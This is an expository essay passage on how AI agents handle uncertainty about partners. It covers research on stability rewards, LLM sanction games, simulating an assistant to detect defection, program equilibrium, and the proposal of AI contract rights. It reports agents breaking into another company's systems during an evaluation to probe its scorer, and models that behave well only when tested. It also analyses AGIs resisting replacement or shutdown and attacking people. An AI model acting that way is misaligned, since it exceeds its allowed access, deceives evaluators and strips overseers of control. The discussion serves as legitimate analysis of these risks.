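Researchers have also built AI agents to prefer predictable partners. Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, trained simulated robots to deal repeatedly with a partner whose strategy could change from one round to the next, depending on what the robot had just done. The robot never saw the strategy itself. It learned to predict it from the previous round, and its total reward combined two parts:

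total reward = (1 − β) × task reward + β × stability reward

The stability reward was higher when the partner's predicted strategy changed less between rounds. The designers chose the reward's weight, β, so they decided how much predictability counted relative to the task.

In a driving task, a fast car had to pass a slower one before both reached a hazard in the middle lane. If the fast car moved left early enough, the slower car kept to the right in the next round. Otherwise, the slower car moved into the lane the fast car had last used to pass. Of the methods Wang and colleagues compared, only theirs learned to avoid every collision. In another task, the robot stopped chasing nearby targets that kept moving and went to a more distant one that it could get to stay still.

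These robots influenced their partners but did not constrain them, because the partners kept all their options. Stability also helped the robots for a reason unrelated to ambiguity aversion, since a robot learns faster how to respond to a partner whose strategy does not keep changing. When the researchers showed a robot its partner's true strategy, it did not need to stabilize the partner in two of the tasks. Stability was a substitute for information in those tasks, so an AI agent that could easily observe its partner might not try to stabilize the partner's behavior.

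In a third task, a robot trained without the stability reward briefly learned to steady its partner's behavior, then stopped because this required a detour that lowered its task reward. In that case, ordinary training did not produce a lasting preference for predictability.

Wang and colleagues point out that stabilising a partner need not lower the robot's long-run task reward if at least one of the partner's stable strategies is as good for the robot as any other strategy the partner could use. If none is, the robot gives up some task reward, as does the AI agent that fixes delivery at 0.5. With β at 1, the robot would optimise only for its partner's stability.

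### Groups with and without sanctions

Language models have sometimes joined groups that can discipline their members. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. At the start of each round, every copy chose between two groups. In one, members could only contribute to a common pot. In the other, they could also reward or punish each other after seeing the contributions. Each token spent on a reward gave another member one token, and each token spent on a punishment took three away.

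| Player | Share choosing the group with sanctions | Punishments for each reward |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 0.50 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 42.9% | 0.22 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| o1-preview | 47.6% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 0.60 |
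| People, in an earlier experiment | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |

Joining the group with sanctions gave players no extra information, because they saw anonymous records of what members of both groups had done. Sanctions also left the other players' options unchanged, although they could reduce the payoff from selfishness. The choice to join therefore falls between monitoring and constraint, and most resembles a contract that pays for results.

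Ambiguity aversion might lead a player to choose this group, since sanctions could rule out the worst behaviour. But an expected-utility player would also choose it if she thought that people contribute more when others can reward or punish them. The models' reasons varied. Copies whose cooperation increased over time were 38 percentage points more likely to mention control than copies whose cooperation collapsed, which more often gave avoiding complexity as a reason. The researchers' list of reasons also included avoiding retaliation, and sanctions make retaliation easier.

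Three of the four models that most often chose the group with sanctions used them almost entirely to reward other players. A player who joined because she feared free riders would presumably want to punish them, though the possibility of punishment may have been enough. The tests ran between January and March 2025 on models that developers have since replaced, and o1-preview and the high-reasoning o3-mini played only one game each. A better test would tell models how often members of each group contribute and vary only how much evidence supports that figure.

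### Running a copy of the partner

An AI agent may be much easier to observe than a person, because anyone who has its code can run it and see what it does. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies what happens when one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate another.

In the main example, Alice has savings of $100,000 and considers letting a company's AI assistant manage them. If the assistant cooperates, she and the company gain $25,000 each. If the company has told it to defect, she loses everything and the company gets $150,000. If she can't test the assistant first, she expects it to defect and declines. Now suppose she can spend $7,000 on a simulation, which runs the assistant in a sealed environment where it cannot tell it is being tested, and learn what it will do.

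Simulation makes a new equilibrium possible, but the company still sometimes defects. If the assistant always cooperated, Alice would save the $7,000 cost of simulating and trust it blindly, and the company could then profit by defecting. In the new equilibrium, the company defects 7 per cent of the time, which makes Alice indifferent between simulating and trusting. She simulates five times out of six, which makes the company indifferent between cooperating and defecting. On average, she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000. The old outcome, in which she walks away, is still an equilibrium too.

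As with inspections, each side's behaviour depends on the other's payoffs. If simulation requires fewer resources, the company defects less, and Alice simulates no more often than before.

Ambiguity changes what Alice does in both directions. The table assumes that she knows only a range for the chance of betrayal.

| Range for the chance of betrayal | Expected-utility Alice | Maxmin Alice |
|---|---|---|
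| 0 to 0.1 | trusts blindly | simulates |
| 0 to 0.3 | simulates | simulates |
| 0 to 0.8 | simulates | walks away |

A little ambiguity makes the maxmin Alice check an assistant that the other Alice would trust, while a lot makes her give up on one that the other Alice would check. Slight doubts can help her in equilibrium. If she is a pure pessimist who gives 5 per cent of the weight to the worst case, the company has to cut its rate of betrayal to about 2 per cent to keep her trusting it some of the time, and her actual average gain rises to about $18,300.

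Simulation can also leave both sides worse off. In another example from Kovařík and colleagues, two partners could run a successful business in which one of them protects the profits with a password. If the other could easily simulate his choice of password, she would steal the money, so he refuses to start the business. Both would prefer simulation to be too difficult to use.

The practical limits are serious. A company could hand over fake code, change the real code afterwards, or refuse to share the code because it contains trade secrets. An advanced AI agent might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. Alice also has to learn exactly what the assistant will do, including the result of any random choice it makes. A language model often picks its words partly at random, so running it many times may reveal only how often it cooperates, and the maxmin player in the running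 example would not pay for that information.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that AI agents that broke into another company's systems during an OpenAI evaluation seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked. It is hard to tell from this case whether the agents disliked ambiguity, because they were trying to get a passing score, and any AI agent that maximises its expected score would value that information.

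### Programs that read each other

Agents can also be transparent to each other. In the theory of program equilibrium, which Kovařík and colleagues trace to the 1980s, each player submits a program to play on her behalf, and each program can read the other. If both players in a prisoner's dilemma submit the instruction "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and defect otherwise", both programs cooperate. A player who switches to a program that defects gains nothing, because the other program then defects too. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the players meet only once.

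This arrangement is brittle because two programs that mean the same thing but differ by a comma would defect against each other. Programs could instead simulate each other, but if each must finish simulating the other before it acts, neither ever finishes. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. When two such programs interact, the chain of simulations almost certainly ends and both cooperate.

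Reading short programs like these removes all ambiguity about how they will behave. But a language model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can yet work out from them alone how it will treat a partner. Two models that exchanged their code would still have to rely on test runs, which have all the limits of simulation.

An AI agent whose program others can read can also have reason to avoid information, even if it is not averse to ambiguity. In an example from Gallow, Sia wants only paperclips. A predictor who has studied its program gives it 100 paperclips in advance if he predicts that it will later pay him 1. If Sia learns the prediction before deciding, it gains nothing by paying, so it will not pay. The predictor foresees this and gives it nothing. Sia would therefore pay up to almost 99 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction, and if the price is 90, it ends up with 9.

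This result assumes that Sia chooses whichever action would be the best news about its total, which is a controversial decision rule, and that it cannot commit in advance. If it could commit to paying the 1 whatever it learned, it would keep 99. Still, the example means that an AI agent's refusal of free information is weaker evidence of ambiguity aversion when its partner can predict what the agent will do.

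### Commitments that make people more predictable

In these examples one player examines or restricts another, but people could instead make themselves easier for AI systems to predict by making promises that a court would enforce. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues for this as protection against conflict with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

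Under current law, a company owns its AI systems and can switch them off or retrain them. If a system's goals overlapped with the company's by only 40 per cent, the company would want to replace it with one whose goals overlapped by 80 per cent. The system would have reason to resist, since it could not pursue its goals once replaced, and its resistance would give people more reason to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting means disabling the other side.

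They reject two remedies that seem simpler. Threatening an AGI with punishment would achieve little, because it already expects to be switched off. A legal right not to be switched off would be hard to believe, because people could withdraw it as AI systems grew more capable. Such a right would also help one side about as much as it hurt the other.

Instead, they propose giving AGIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. People could then promise an AGI computing power in return for a cancer treatment, for example, and both would gain. After many such exchanges, peace would be worth more to each side than victory, because victory would end the trade.

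Ambiguity aversion matters only after trade has changed the original dilemma. Suppose each side's payoffs are as follows.

| What one side does | If the other stays peaceful | If the other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stays peaceful, without trade | 50 | 0 |
| Stays peaceful, with trade | 100 | 0 |
| Attacks | 60 | 20 |

Without trade, attacking is better whatever the other side does, so an AGI's beliefs about people and its attitude to ambiguity don't affect its choice. With trade, peace is better if the other side has more than a one-in-three chance of staying peaceful. Suppose the AGI knows only that this chance is between 0.3 and 0.8. An expected-utility AGI uses the midpoint, 0.55, and stays peaceful because peace has an expected payoff of 55, compared with 42 for attacking. A maxmin AGI judges each option by its worst case, which is 0.3 for both. It attacks because peace is then worth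 30 and attacking 32.

If the lowest possible chance of peace rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the AGI switches from attacking to peace, because peace is then worth 40 and attacking 36. The same increase was worth nothing to the maxmin AI agent in the running example, because that agent could safely stay out. The AGI has no safe way to stay out, so commitments that rule out people's worst behaviour could matter most to an AGI that is averse to ambiguity.

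Courts can enforce only small promises. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a contract between humans and AGIs not to destroy each other would be worthless, since nobody would be left to sue after a breach. Trade therefore has to make peace more likely indirectly, by giving both sides something to lose. An expected-utility AGI might find this convincing. A maxmin AGI might still put the lowest chance of peace at 0.3, because a long record of honoured small contracts doesn't show what people would do if they felt threatened.

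The remedy also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could keep a comparative advantage as AI systems improve, though some commentators expect human work to lose all its value. If an hour of an AGI's time is worth $1,000 in research and $50 in bookkeeping, the AGI does better to pay a person for the bookkeeping, even if he is much slower. But hiring him makes sense only while the AGI's time is scarce. If running another copy for an hour cost less than hiring the person, the AGI would not need him.

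Predictability can be exploited too. An AGI that knew exactly which breaches people would take to court could commit all the others, just as the inspected party in the earlier example cheated once he knew inspections were rare. Contracts limit this danger by making people predictable only about particular bargains. Property rights create another danger, since an AGI could save what it earns from peaceful trade and use it later to win a conflict. Before granting such rights, people would need to know what the AGI intended to do with its wealth, and they may be unable to find out.
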